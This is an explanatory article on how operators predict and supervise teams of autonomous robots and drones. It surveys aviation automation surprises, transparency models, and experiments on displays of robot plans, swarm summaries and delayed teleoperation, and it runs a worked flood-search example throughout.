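# Predictability and What-If Analysis in Human-Autonomy Teaming

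## What it means for an operator to predict a robot team

In human-autonomy teaming, people work interdependently towards a shared goal with machines that make some of their own decisions. Predictability is how well team members can anticipate each other's actions and rely on those expectations. What-if analysis is the related practice of asking what would happen if an action, constraint or condition were different. Both matter most to the operator, who supervises, directs or works with the robots, because one operator is often responsible for several machines and cannot watch them all at once. The subject draws on robotics, automated planning and human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems. Much of its vocabulary comes from the airline cockpits of the 1980s and 1990s.

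### Surprises in the cockpit

By the 1980s some airliners carried computers that could fly much of a route once the crew had programmed them. Wiener (1989), in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, reported a three-year study of crews at two US airlines who flew one such aircraft, the Boeing 757. The pilots were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how the automation affected their workload, errors and ability to manage the flight. Three questions from Wiener's work with pilots are still used: What is it doing? Why is it doing that? What will it do next? A pilot who does not know what the autopilot is doing, or why, has little basis for predicting what it will do next.

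Pilots still asked those questions a decade later. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) added others, such as "How did I get into this mode?" A mode is a setting that changes how the system responds to the same input. Questions like these point to an automation surprise, which occurs when a machine does something its operator did not expect or fails to do what they expected.

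A pilot's idea of what the aircraft will do becomes wrong well before the crew is surprised. This happens when the pilot enters an instruction that would be right in one mode while the system is in another, or when the system changes mode by itself because of sensor readings and its internal logic. Nothing looks amiss until the aircraft flies past the point where it should have begun to descend, or through the altitude at which it should have levelled off.

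Pilots of the more advanced Airbus A320, whose automation has a high degree of autonomy and authority, also reported surprises. Drawing on several studies of crews, Woods and Sarter concluded that pilots generally discovered their misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays of the automation's state, which could leave too little time to recover. Part of the reason was that the mode labels on the main flight display showed only the current setting. Woods and Sarter recommended the moving map as a model, since it showed where the flight was heading.

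They found that surprise was most likely when three conditions coincided: the automation acts without an instruction immediately beforehand, the user only partly understands how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and what it will do next.

Most surprises do no harm. In *Models of Automation Surprise*, De Boer and Dekker (2017) analysed questionnaires from 200 airline pilots, whom they considered representative of Dutch commercial pilots, and estimated about three surprises per pilot per year. In 90% of cases the aircraft did not end up in an undesired state, and one pilot reported damage. Of the 176 pilots who said how their latest surprise was discovered, 89% had noticed it themselves, 7% credited an alerting system and 5% a fellow pilot. This fits the earlier account only loosely, because the question did not separate pilots who noticed the surprise on a display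 from those who noticed it in the aircraft's movement. The answers about causes are even harder to interpret. Pilots named a system malfunction in 63% of cases, which De Boer and Dekker took as a sign that the pilots had not understood the system, because aviation systems are very reliable. That may be so, but some of the systems may have malfunctioned as the pilots reported.

### Mental models and situation awareness

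A mental model is a person's internal account of how a system works, used to predict what it will do. Pilots' models of their automation have gaps. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five events in which cockpit automation had behaved unexpectedly. The share of complete and correct explanations ranged from 19% to 86% across events, and it fell as the automation became more complex. Performance was unrelated to flight experience or experience with automation. These results do not measure prediction directly, because explaining an event on paper is a different task from foreseeing it in the air. Still, the lack of a relation with experience is evidence against the idea that operators will learn to predict a complicated machine just through more hours of use.

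Situation awareness is a wider notion because it covers the whole situation, not only the machine. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of the situation, understanding what they mean, and projecting how they will develop in the near future. In the case of the aircraft that flies through its target altitude, the pilot may have perceived the altitude and the mode label correctly. If the pilot did not understand that the aircraft would not level off in that mode, comprehension failed, and so did the projection based on it. Mistakes at the first two levels therefore carry over into projection. Projection can also fail on its own, when someone understands the present but misjudges how fast things are changing. The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, a scheme for deciding what a machine should display to its operator,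 is based on these levels.

### From automation to teammates

An autopilot is fairly easy to predict compared with the machines that researchers now want to put into teams. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) compares two machines that a pilot might trust with his life. Pilots readily accept an autopilot, setting heading and altitude much as one picks a floor in a lift. The same pilot would probably balk at flying a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of a trusted wingman. The autopilot performs a rigid function that the pilot can check, whereas the drone would have to respond to threats that nobody listed in advance, and the pilot would have to believe that it would help when needed.

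In their terms, automation does a narrow, well-defined task within limits that a designer or operator has fixed beforehand, while autonomy has some authority to direct its own actions and can adapt to circumstances its designers did not foresee. They concede that the line is blurred. Machines are deterministic, they write, so the difference lies "in the eye of the human beholder". This is the right view for prediction, because an operator who cannot see the input to a drone's software gains nothing from knowing that the same input would always produce the same output.

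Human teams deal with the same difficulty partly through shared mental models, overlapping knowledge that lets members form accurate expectations of one another. According to Lyons and colleagues, these models cover the equipment, the task, the members' abilities and weaknesses, and how members depend on each other. An operator may know a drone's flight characteristics thoroughly without knowing which other drone will take over its work.

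A group of human-factors specialists gave robotics and software researchers the best-known version of the idea that people and machines must be able to predict each other.

According to *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004), people who coordinate must agree to work together, maintain shared knowledge and assumptions, be able to redirect one another, and be mutually predictable. In highly interdependent work, people can plan their own actions only when they can accurately predict what the others will do. Skilled teams become predictable through long experience together and their own habits of coordination, while bureaucracies with high staff turnover rely on written procedures. People also signal when they are about to become unpredictable. For example, a driver rushing someone to hospital turns on the emergency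 lights, and other drivers stop expecting normal behaviour.

The third of the ten challenges extends this to machines. An agent should be reasonably predictable to its teammates and reasonably able to predict them. For an operator and a robot team, mutual predictability therefore means that the operator can predict the robots and they can predict the operator.

Klein and colleagues saw a trade-off between adaptability and predictability. A machine that adapts to its operator's working style may become harder to predict, and the operator may then hesitate to adapt in return. They suggested explicit limits on the machine's behaviour, which people could set and change while it was running, so that the operator would have fewer possible behaviours to consider. They also thought the machines of 2004 were very poor at reading people. Machines have improved a great deal since, but the trade-off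 remains because a more capable robot can do more things.

### Observability, predictability and directability

Designers need something more specific than advice to make robots good teammates. An early answer had two parts. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, asked for observability, so that users can see what automated agents are doing and will do next, and directability, so that users can redirect them smoothly. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, made predictability a requirement of its own and gave each requirement two sides:

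- Observability is how well team members can see each other's status, knowledge and intentions. A robot must make the relevant facts visible, and its teammates must be able to notice and interpret them.
- Predictability means that a member's actions are regular enough for others to rely on when they plan. In return, that member takes the others' likely actions into account.
- Directability is how well team members can influence each other's actions. It includes orders, but also suggestions and warnings, and it includes taking direction as well as giving it.

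Johnson and colleagues illustrate the need for all three with an earlier field study of scientists who worked with a robot in a desert. The scientists could not watch the robot carry out their commands, so they struggled to work out what had gone wrong. Some of its decisions puzzled them, and they had no authority over certain actions that only the robot could perform.

Johnson and colleagues want enough of each property to support the ways team members depend on one another. Their method of interdependence analysis is meant to identify these dependencies. They warn that too much information can be as harmful as too little. They use "predictability" broadly, to cover both whether an action matches an observer's expectation and whether the observer can infer something from the action. Other roboticists separate the two and use "legibility" for how easily an observer can infer a robot's goal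 from the start of its movement or plan.

The *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018), written for the US research organisation MITRE, treats predictability as a forward-looking extension of observability. Whether to give it a separate heading is partly a choice of classification, but there is a practical reason to separate the two. An operator can see a robot perfectly and have no idea what it will do next, or can lose sight of a robot that has dropped out of radio contact and still know quite well where it will be in five minutes.

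### Four things to predict

In an invented example, a river has flooded a town, and one operator on the west bank supervises four drones searching for stranded people. Drones 1 and 2 search the west bank. Drone 3 searches the east bank, where radio reception is poor, and drone 4 hovers over the river to relay its messages. The flood has damaged the only bridge, and nobody knows whether a rescue truck can still cross. The radio fails for minutes at a time, and the drones then continue without the operator. All three of Woods and Sarter's conditions are present: the drones act without new instructions, feedback is weak, and the operator is unlikely to have a complete mental model of the four drones and how they interact.

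Suppose drone 3 stops halfway along a street and turns towards the river. It may be going back to recharge, flying to a spot with better reception, or following up a heat signal that could be a person. The operator wants to know what the drone will do next. That depends on its goal, its current state and its policy, which is the rule that gives its action for each state.

An operator who understands each drone separately could still fail to predict the team's joint behaviour. For example, if drone 4 leaves to recharge, drone 3 loses its relay. Drone 2 might then take over the relay, and its own streets would go unsearched unless drone 1 picked them up. This chain of events follows from the rules the drones use to share out work.

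The operator also has to predict the future situation, much of which the drones don't control. The water may rise, it will get dark, and people may move from one roof to another. An operator can foresee every flight path correctly and still be wrong about whether the search will reach the school before the water does. An operator may also be confident that the drones will cover the east bank by dusk without knowing which drone will search which street.

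An operator may also need to predict the effect of changing the plan. Suppose the operator is deciding whether drone 3 should break off its search now to inspect a bridge. The inspection would leave part of the search undone, but if the bridge is sound, a truck could cross an hour earlier. To decide, the operator must compare two futures, one with the inspection and one without, at most one of which will happen. This is a what-if query. A forecast of the present plan, however accurate, describes only the future without the inspection.

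MITRE's definition of predictability explicitly covers two of these concerns. McDermott and colleagues apply the term to the "transparency of future intentions, states, and activities" of the automated partner and to a projection of the future situation if current trajectories continue. This breadth is useful because a display that showed only the drones' intended routes would leave out the rising water. But the definition refers to a single automated partner, so a designer has to add the interactions among four drones. The projection also assumes that nothing alters those trajectories. The guide covers alternatives under a separate heading, "exploring the solution space", which calls for automation that generates distinct courses of action and lets people compare their consequences. A design team that used only the predictability section could build a good forecast and still leave the operator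 with no way to ask about the bridge.

The definition also covers only the operator's predictions about the machine, whereas Klein and colleagues asked for prediction in both directions. In the flood search, drone 3 finds two people on a roof while the radio is down. It could stay above them or fly back into radio range to report. The better choice depends on what the operator already knows and will do next. Flying back wastes time if the operator has seen the same roof in an earlier image and is about to send a boat, but staying could leave the people stranded if the operator believes the street is empty. The drone cannot contact the operator to find out, so its software needs an estimate of the operator's beliefs and likely actions, which a theory-of-mind model provides. The operator also has to guess which option the drone will choose.

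## How a robot team shares its state, plans and intentions

A robot's software already stores its current task, the steps it plans to take, and the conditions that would make it do something else, which is much of what the operator needs to predict its behavior. To be useful, this information has to reach the operator's screen and be combined with reports from the other robots before it goes out of date.

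### From one drone's report to a team picture

Suppose drone 3 in the flood search sends a report every few seconds while it has a radio link. A useful report might look like this:

| Item | Drone 3's report | What it helps the operator predict |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Searching Mill Street | What the drone will do for the next few minutes |
| Goal | Check every roof on the east bank by dusk | What it will do after this street |
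| Plan step | House 12 of 30, due to finish at 15:16 | Where it will be shortly |
| Health | Battery at 40%, camera working | How long it can continue |
| Trigger for next change | Diverts to a heat signal that could be a person; returns to charge at 25% battery | What would interrupt the plan |
| Time | 15:10 | How far to rely on the other items |

The trigger is easy to leave out, but it warns the operator of changes the drone will make without an instruction. Pilots had no such warning when sensor readings caused their automation to change mode.

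*Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) describes Drone Response, a research system for emergency missions with several drones. Each drone sends a ground station its position, battery level, health, current task and the changes it might make. Programs on the ground station combine these reports and send the result to the operator's displays.

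When robots combine their reports, they have to work out which ones describe the same person or object. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) describes a river-rescue scenario, drawn up with the help of emergency responders, in which several drones detect a victim at the same time. The drones have to compare images and estimated coordinates to tell whether they have found the same person. In a canyon with weak satellite signals, the coordinates may be too rough to settle this, and a human may have to decide. If the software wrongly treats two people as one, the second disappears from the map. *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a 2026 report on the use of swarms in emergencies, treats this as an ethical and political matter. It concludes that the way a swarm collects, merges and shows its data determines whether the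 operator sees someone as a victim, a rescuer or a danger.

### The coloured tokens of Drone Response

Each drone in Drone Response runs a state machine, which is a set of states, such as "searching" or "returning home", and the events that move the drone from one state to another. The operator's task display brings these state machines together in four steps:

1. A drone's software detects an event, such as a possible victim in the camera image, and moves to a new state.
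2. The drone sends the new state to the ground station.
3. A program there merges the states and transitions of all active drones into one diagram.
4. The program places a coloured token for each drone on that drone's current state.

In the published example, the green delivery drone is on standby, the red and orange drones are searching, the purple drone is doing surveillance, and the blue drone has detected a victim. The paths out of each state show what may happen next. In the river-rescue scenarios, a drone that has found a victim starts tracking and may ask another drone to deliver a flotation device. So an operator who sees the blue token reach "victim detected" has reason to watch the green one.

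The merged diagram stays small. Five drones with eight states each could be in 32,768 (8^5) combinations of states, but the diagram needs at most 40 nodes, and fewer if the drones share states. However, it leaves out how the drones affect each other. In the flood search, a path from "relaying" to "returning to charge" would show that drone 4 may leave, but not that drone 3 would then lose its radio link. Some paths may also apply only to certain drones, since a drone that carries no flotation device cannot deliver one. A path shows what may happen next, but a forecast is needed to show how likely it is and when it will happen.

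Drone Response also explains why a drone changes its behaviour. The drone sends the event, its response and the reason to the ground station, which fits them into a sentence template. For example, a drone may descend by 8 metres in misty weather because visibility is limited. An operator who knows this can expect other drones to descend when they reach the mist. Cleland-Huang and colleagues illustrate all these displays with worked examples, but don't test whether they help operators predict what the drones will do.

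### Agents that expose their intentions

A display can show only what the robot's software keeps, and some software discards information an operator would want. Archibald, Calder and colleagues (2021), in *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, found this problem in a language for programming belief-desire-intention agents. Such an agent's beliefs are the facts it holds about the world, its desires are what it is meant to bring about, and its intentions are the desires it is currently acting on. In the original language, an agent dropped an intention once it had succeeded or failed. If "search Mill Street" vanished from drone 3's list of intentions, the operator could not tell whether anyone had searched the street.

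Archibald and colleagues changed the language so that the agent labels each task as pending, active, successful or failed. They also added an estimate of progress:

progress = position of the latest step in the sequence ÷ length of the full sequence

For example, a sequence might have four elements: the event that starts the task, the choice of a plan, and two actions. After the first action, the agent is at the third of four elements, so progress is 75%. If that action fails and the agent switches to a plan with three actions, the new sequence has five elements and the agent is at the second, so progress falls to 40%. The operator can see from this fall that the agent has started again. The percentage is a poor guide to time, though, because choosing a plan counts as much as flying across town, and the agent is at 40% before it has carried out any action in its new plan.

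The agents can also direct attention. A designer writes rules that create a new task whenever an agent forms a certain belief. In the example, a drone with a faulty engine lands, and its belief that it has parked triggers a rule that makes it send its coordinates to a human teammate.

Archibald and colleagues verified the design by model checking, in which software explores every state that a model can reach. Their drone model had 44 states. A task in progress was not labelled "pending" in any of them. Completed intentions always led to "success" and blocked ones to "failure", and the belief that the drone had parked always led to the task of notifying a person. No finite set of test flights could give the same assurance about the program's internal records. But the proof does not cover whether the drone is where its sensors indicate, or whether the message gets through and somebody reads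 it. It also guarantees only that the notification task will be created eventually, not that it will be created by a deadline.

Even a complete and honest report may be too long to read. Persiani and Hellström (2025), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, propose that a robot should report the steps that most improve the operator's understanding. In simplified form, the value of a report *o* is

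gain(*o*) = log P(plan | *o*) − log P(plan)

where P(plan) is the robot's estimate of how probable the operator considers its actual plan. Suppose drone 3 is going back to recharge, but the operator thinks it equally likely to be recharging, looking for better reception or following a heat signal. "Flying towards the river" fits all three, so the gain is zero. "Landing at the charging station" fits only one. It raises the probability of the right plan from one third to one, a gain of about 1.6 bits if the logarithm is to base 2.

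In tests on standard planning problems, the method tended to pick actions close to the goal first. Reading out the plan backwards did equally well for the first tenth of the actions and was consistently more informative than reading it forwards. This suggests that designers could simply have the drone report where it will end up before how it will get there. However, the tests concerned single robots, and the method needs a good estimate of what the operator already believes.

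### Coordinating robots with phase lines

Another way to make a team's plan visible is to write it in a notation the operator already uses. Military planners draw phase lines across a map to control where and when units move. A unit advances to a line, reports, and waits for permission to go on. If robots use phase lines the same way, their operator knows where they will stop next, even without knowing exactly how they will get there.

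The Planning Execution to After-Action Review toolset (PETAAR) is meant to turn such map sketches into instructions for robots. In a pilot study at the US Military Academy, Aldridge, Errico and colleagues (*Integrating Human-Robot Teaming Dynamics into Mission Planning Tools*, 2025) asked 22 people to move four simulated robots across a field in a wedge formation, stopping at three phase lines. Everyone did the mission in two ways. In one condition, they placed a separate waypoint for each robot at each line. In the PETAAR condition, they placed one waypoint per line for the whole team, and the robots kept the formation themselves. Every 30 seconds, a researcher tested their situation awareness with a yes-or-no question, such as whether the robots could crash into each other.

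| Average result | Separate waypoints | PETAAR |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on situation awareness | 87.6% | 92.8% |
| Formation score, out of 12 | 9.45 | 12 |
| Time to finish | 4.05 minutes | 4.32 minutes |
| Cognitive load, out of 100 | 14.2 | 12.5 |
| Usability, out of 100 | 68.9 | 69.4 |

Of the five differences, only those in situation awareness and formation were statistically significant. The formation result was nearly guaranteed, because the PETAAR robots were programmed to hold a perfect wedge. The gain in situation awareness is more interesting but hard to attribute to any one cause. The PETAAR participants planned in a different interface, did so before the robots set off, and had less to do while they moved, so they may just have had more attention to spare. Both conditions used phase lines, so the study compares manual with automatic coordination and cannot show what the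 lines contribute. Aldridge and colleagues describe the mission as very simple, with flat ground and a plan that never changed.

### Why individual reports are not enough for large teams

Plans in a larger team can change faster than anyone can read them. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated emergency at a chemical plant with 40 robots and one operator. A large language model proposed the steps of each task, and formal rules constrained their order. In 11 minutes the team handled 41 tasks made up of 155 subtasks. For one representative group of robots, the software ran its subtask assignment 43 times, about once every 15 seconds. Some changes were sensible but hard to foresee. For example, the software redirected a vehicle that was on its way to fetch water because a drone had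 spotted a closer source, which cut the job from 40 seconds to 23.

The system prompts the operator only at certain events, such as a choice between two plans. It reduced interventions by 77% compared with earlier methods, although the operator still performed 140 interface operations, about one every five seconds. An operator with a lighter workload may still not know what the robots will do next.

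Team size can change during a mission too. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people short clips of up to 24 simulated drones and asked them for the colour of the one that vanished. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy. When the number rose by eight, accuracy was lower than for an unchanged swarm of the same size. After small reductions, participants still reported a raised workload. The task measured how well people keep track of drones, and an operator who has lost track of a drone is less able to predict what it will do.

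Sharing plans is harder in a robot swarm because no robot stores a plan for the whole group. Each robot follows simple rules based on its neighbours, and the group's behaviour emerges from these interactions. An operator could therefore read every robot's report without learning where the swarm is going.

An aggregate display summarises the swarm instead. Walker (2017), in *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors*, tested how well such summaries support prediction. Twenty-six people watched 256 simulated robots for 30 seconds and drew the area they thought the swarm would cover at the end. Walker scored each drawing by its overlap with the actual area:

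accuracy = area in both shapes ÷ area in either shape

Participants' accuracy averaged 50.5% when they saw every robot and 51.2% when they saw only the swarm's centre and an ellipse around it, which is not a significant difference. Accuracy was lower, at 46.9% and 45.5%, with two displays that showed only a few "leader" robots. An ellipse takes five numbers to describe, whereas the positions and headings of 256 robots take 768, so a swarm with a poor radio link could send only the ellipse and save a lot of bandwidth with little loss of accuracy.

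The type of movement mattered more than the display. Accuracy was 65.8% when the robots spread out, 43.1% when they gathered at a point and 40.0% when they flocked in a common direction. Spreading out may have scored higher partly because it is easier to overlap with a large area than a small one. In a separate experiment with 72 people, gathering was the easiest behaviour to recognise among randomly moving robots. So people can identify what a swarm is doing and still be poor at predicting where it will end up. They may also misjudge where it is now. *Human perception and prediction of robot swarm motion* describes an earlier finding that the direction a stationary swarm seemed to be heading biased people's judgements of its centre.

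Summaries do not suit every task. *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) compared an abstract display of each group with a display of individual drones. Operators supervised four groups of 200 simulated drones, and each group had to choose the best of several sites. Operators performed better with the abstract display, which also narrowed the differences between those of differing ability. But the paper cites an earlier experiment on steering around obstacles in which abstract displays did worse. An operator who needs to find out why one drone has failed will want that drone's own report, so a good display of a large team probably has to offer both summaries and individual reports.

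### Waiting before the next command

Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) argued in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* that when a swarm responds badly to a command, it can be better for the operator to wait than to correct it at once. They called this neglect benevolence.

In one simulation, 21 people steered 40 robots to search for hidden targets. When the operator sent a heading, each robot interpreted it slightly differently because of errors in its sense of direction. Every two seconds, each robot then replaced its heading with the average of its own and its neighbours'. Given time, connected robots converged on a common direction. A new command brought the errors back, so the averaging had to start again.

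Participants also did the task with a 10-second delay in each direction, so they saw the effect of a command only after 20 seconds. They sent fewer commands, 17.8 on average instead of 27.8, and the swarm held together better. Walker and colleagues took this as support for neglect benevolence. The support is indirect, because participants also found fewer targets, 16.7 instead of 19.9. It seems that waiting helped cohesion but outdated information hurt the search. A display of the robots' projected positions recovered most of the loss.

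Later work tested the timing of commands directly. Let *T*(*w*) be the total time, including the wait, that the swarm takes to reach a new goal if the operator waits *w* seconds before sending the command. Neglect benevolence occurs when *T*(*w*) is smaller than *T*(0) for some wait *w*. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) compared people's timing with the optimum in a task where a swarm changes shape. People learned to come close to the optimum, and displays of the quantities on which the robots were converging could improve their performance. This is better evidence than the search experiment, and designers can use it to choose what to show operators, namely how far the robots still are from agreement.

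### When the shared picture is wrong

Every report describes a past state. Cleland-Huang and colleagues warn that a static snapshot is out of date within seconds, while people need time to read it and decide. If reassignments in the chemical-plant simulation came at random, once every 15 seconds on average, a picture of the group's plan that was 10 seconds old would have missed at least one about half the time. Many reassignments would not change a given robot's task, so the picture of any single robot would usually stay accurate for longer.

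A lost message is worse than a late one because the operator cannot tell what the silence means. If drone 3 reports only when something changes, silence could mean an uneventful search or a broken link. Regular reports solve this if the display shows when the last one arrived.

Robots can also hold conflicting information. After a radio failure, drone 2 may still list drone 4 as the relay when drone 4 has left to recharge. If the ground station always accepts the latest message, a new report from drone 2 could overwrite a correct entry with outdated information. The ground station should therefore compare reports by when the robots made their observations rather than when they sent them. The operator may also have information that the robots lack. In an experiment in *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Wasura, 2025), operators used a tablet to mark hazardous areas unknown to the swarm.

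Sometimes the operator and the robot act on different interpretations of the same situation. Cleland-Huang and colleagues describe a drone flying low beside a river. Reflections from the water disturb its sensors and trigger an emergency landing. The operator orders it to climb, but once its autonomy resumes, the cycle may repeat. The researchers suggest detecting such cycles and restricting the drone's autonomy until the operator restores it. Operators can also send a command after the drone has finished the action they wanted to stop. To prevent pointless commands, Drone Response disables buttons that don't apply to the drone's current state, but this works only if the ground station's record of that state is correct.

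Sending more alerts doesn't necessarily help, because too many will bury the important ones. Drone Response always shows alerts marked as essential. It ranks the rest from 1 to 5 and leaves them out if they would exceed a limit. This makes the ranking critical, because a "changed plan" alert may seem routine compared with "low battery" but be the one that would have prevented a surprise.

In the flood search, drone 4 leaves to recharge just after drone 3's report at 15:10, and drone 3 loses its link. At 15:12, with 12 houses on Mill Street still to check, drone 3 detects a heat signal two streets away and diverts to it. The operator's display still shows drone 3's token on "searching" and a finishing time of 15:16, so at 15:17 the operator assumes that Mill Street is clear and sends the only free boat elsewhere. When drone 2 takes over as relay at 15:20, drone 3 reappears on the display over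 a different street. Its report was accurate when it was sent, and the drone has followed its rules.

A better display would have greyed out the token soon after 15:10 and shown the age of the report. It could also have listed the triggers from that report, so the operator could see that drone 3 might have diverted to a heat signal. Above all, it would have kept Mill Street marked unconfirmed until drone 3 reported the search complete. The operator still wouldn't have known where the drone was, but would have had a reason to hold the boat back.

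## Showing the operator what is expected to happen

The 15:16 finishing time that misled the operator in the flood search was projected from drone 3's plan. At 15:10 the drone had 18 houses left on Mill Street and was checking about three a minute, so it needed six more minutes. The arithmetic was right, but the drone left its plan, and the display didn't show how likely that was.

### Running the plan forward

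Software typically makes a projection in four steps:

1. It takes each robot's latest known state, such as its position, speed and battery level, and the time of that report.
2. It takes the robot's remaining plan.
3. It runs a model forward from that state. The model describes how the state changes as the robot carries out the plan, for example how fast it moves and drains its battery.
4. It displays the results the operator needs, such as paths, arrival times, remaining resources and likely outcomes, along with their uncertainty.

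Suppose drone 3 uses one percentage point of battery a minute. It had 40% at 15:10, so it will reach its 25% limit at 15:25, nine minutes after it finishes the street. If a headwind doubles its consumption, it will reach the limit between 15:17 and 15:18, and a short delay could leave houses unchecked. If the display shows a range from 15:17 to 15:25 instead of only "15:25", the operator can see that the margin may be small.

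Small errors in the model add up as it projects further ahead. If the model has a drone's speed wrong by a constant 1 metre per second, the projected position is off by 60 metres after one minute and 600 metres after ten. Errors that fluctuate add up more slowly because they partly cancel out. If the speed error changes independently every second, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1 metre per second, the typical position error is about 8 metres after one minute and 24 after ten. Designers therefore need to know what kind of error they have before deciding how quickly the displayed uncertainty should widen between position reports, which shrink it again.

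Uncertainty also grows with team size. If each of four robots independently keeps to its displayed plan with probability 0.9, all four do so with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, so at least one forecast will be wrong about a third of the time.

Robots in a team are rarely independent, though. A gust of wind or a radio failure can disrupt several at once, and when drone 4 leaves to recharge, drone 2 has to change its plan too. With the same 0.9 for each robot, the probability that all four keep to their plans could be anywhere from 0.6, if no two ever deviate together, to 0.9, if all four always deviate together. An operator can't work out the team's probability from four separate forecasts marked "90%", so the software should calculate it from the ways the robots depend on each other.

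### Predictive displays for delayed control

People who steer a robot over a slow link need projections of only a few seconds. Without these projections, operators tend to send a command, wait to see its effect and then send another, a habit known as "move-and-wait". A predictive display shows where the commands already sent will take the robot.

Cardinaels, Ramakers and colleagues (2026), in *Every Move You Make*, tested three such displays on 24 people who had never operated a remote robot. They drove a simulated wheeled robot over lunar terrain with a delay of 2.56 seconds between a command and its visible effect, the theoretical minimum for a signal to reach the Moon and return. Each participant used a plain delayed video and three additions to it:

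- The Network display showed each key press as a block moving along a timeline, so that participants could see when it would take effect.
- The Path display drew the route the robot would follow if it executed the commands perfectly.
- The Envelope display drew the same route inside a band that marked the furthest the robot could stray because of slipping wheels, slopes and similar disturbances.

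The Path display calculates the robot's forward speed *v* and turning rate *ω* from the speeds of its left and right wheels, *v*L and *v*R, and the distance *d* between them:

*v* = (*v*L + *v*R) ÷ 2  and  *ω* = (*v*R − *v*L) ÷ *d*

For example, if the wheels are 0.3 metres apart and run at 0.20 and 0.23 metres per second, the robot moves at 0.215 metres per second and turns left at 0.1 radians per second. Over 2.56 seconds it will travel about 55 centimetres and turn about 15 degrees. The Envelope display repeats the calculation with the wheel speeds that the worst disturbances would produce.

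Compared with plain video, the Path display shortened the task, lowered mental demand and reduced move-and-wait. The Envelope display lowered mental demand but had no significant effect on task time or move-and-wait, and the Network display had no measurable effect. It seems people needed to know where the robot would go more than when it would respond. Projected positions also helped in the swarm experiment with a 20-second delay.

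The Envelope result is harder to interpret because that display included the path, which had helped when shown alone. The band may have distracted people or made them more cautious. Its edges showed worst cases, so the robot would usually have stayed well inside them. The band was also more trustworthy than it would be on the Moon, since the researchers had written the disturbances and knew their limits. Cliffs and boundaries kept the robot on its route, so the experiment measured speed but not how well people avoided danger, where a warning about possible deviations might matter most.

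### Three levels of transparency

An operator who supervises robots without steering them needs forecasts over a longer period, and reasons to believe them. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, sets out what a machine should show such an operator. Its model of the same name (SAT) has three levels that match those of situation awareness.

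| Level | What the machine shows | Example for drone 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions | Searching Mill Street, then Quay Street |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | Mill Street comes first because the water is rising fastest there |
| 3 | Projected future states, likely consequences, chance of success and uncertainty | Will finish between 15:16 and 15:19 with about 34% battery |

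The levels do not have to build on each other. According to Chen and colleagues, an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome, without the reasoning. They also expected extra information to add to the operator's workload, although a machine that calculates projections saves the operator from calculating them.

The model's purpose is to help operators trust a machine as much as it deserves. The 2014 report states that "it is not expected that trust will increase with transparency", since a clear view of an unreliable machine should make people trust it less. Several of the experiments below report higher trust, which is an improvement only if people also become better at telling good advice from bad.

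*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) later extended the model to information that passes from the operator to the machine. In one example, a machine lists three constraints behind its plan, and an operator who knows that one no longer applies can tell the machine to ignore it. In the flood search, the drones might be avoiding an area that was closed to aircraft an hour ago and has since reopened.

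### Choosing between plans for several vehicles

The best-known tests of the model came from IMPACT, a US military project on software that plans missions for several unmanned vehicles. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) asked college students to direct a mixed group of vehicles defending a base. For each mission, a software agent recommended a Plan A and offered a Plan B. Plan A was wrong in three out of eight missions because of outside information, such as intelligence reports, that the student had to consider.

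Every participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. The simplest showed only the plans. The second added the agent's reasons, such as each vehicle's speed and coverage, and the third also showed uncertainty. Performance and trust rose as the displays showed more information, but response time and workload did not.

The detailed figures make the third display less impressive. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department, reports how often participants accepted Plan A when it was right. Showing the reasons raised this rate by 11 percentage points to 87%. Adding uncertainty raised it to 89%, but the further gain was not significant.

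It is also doubtful that the third display tested projection. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe it as projection including uncertainty, but the additions Bhaskara lists are see-through icons and statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed". The operator learns from these that a forecast may be wrong, but not what the forecast is.

In a follow-up, Stowers and colleagues tested projected outcomes and uncertainty separately. Their first display showed the plans and reasons, and the second added projected outcomes, such as which vehicle would probably arrive first. The third added uncertainty and showed the assumption the agent had made, for example that the search would be short. Participants again performed best with the most information. Their workload did not rise, and they trusted the agent's ability to analyse information more. However, they took longer to respond,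 and in an early report they rated the display with uncertainty as less usable. That report gave no statistics for accuracy, so Bhaskara could not tell how much of the gain was due to chance.

### Monitoring a robotic squad member

A second series of experiments used a simulated Autonomous Squad Member, a small robot that carries supplies for a group of soldiers. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) had three groups of 15 students monitor the robot on a map. The first group saw the current state of four resources, such as battery and communications. The second also saw zones that would help or hinder the robot. The third saw all of this plus the expected state of each resource at the end of the route, with its uncertainty.

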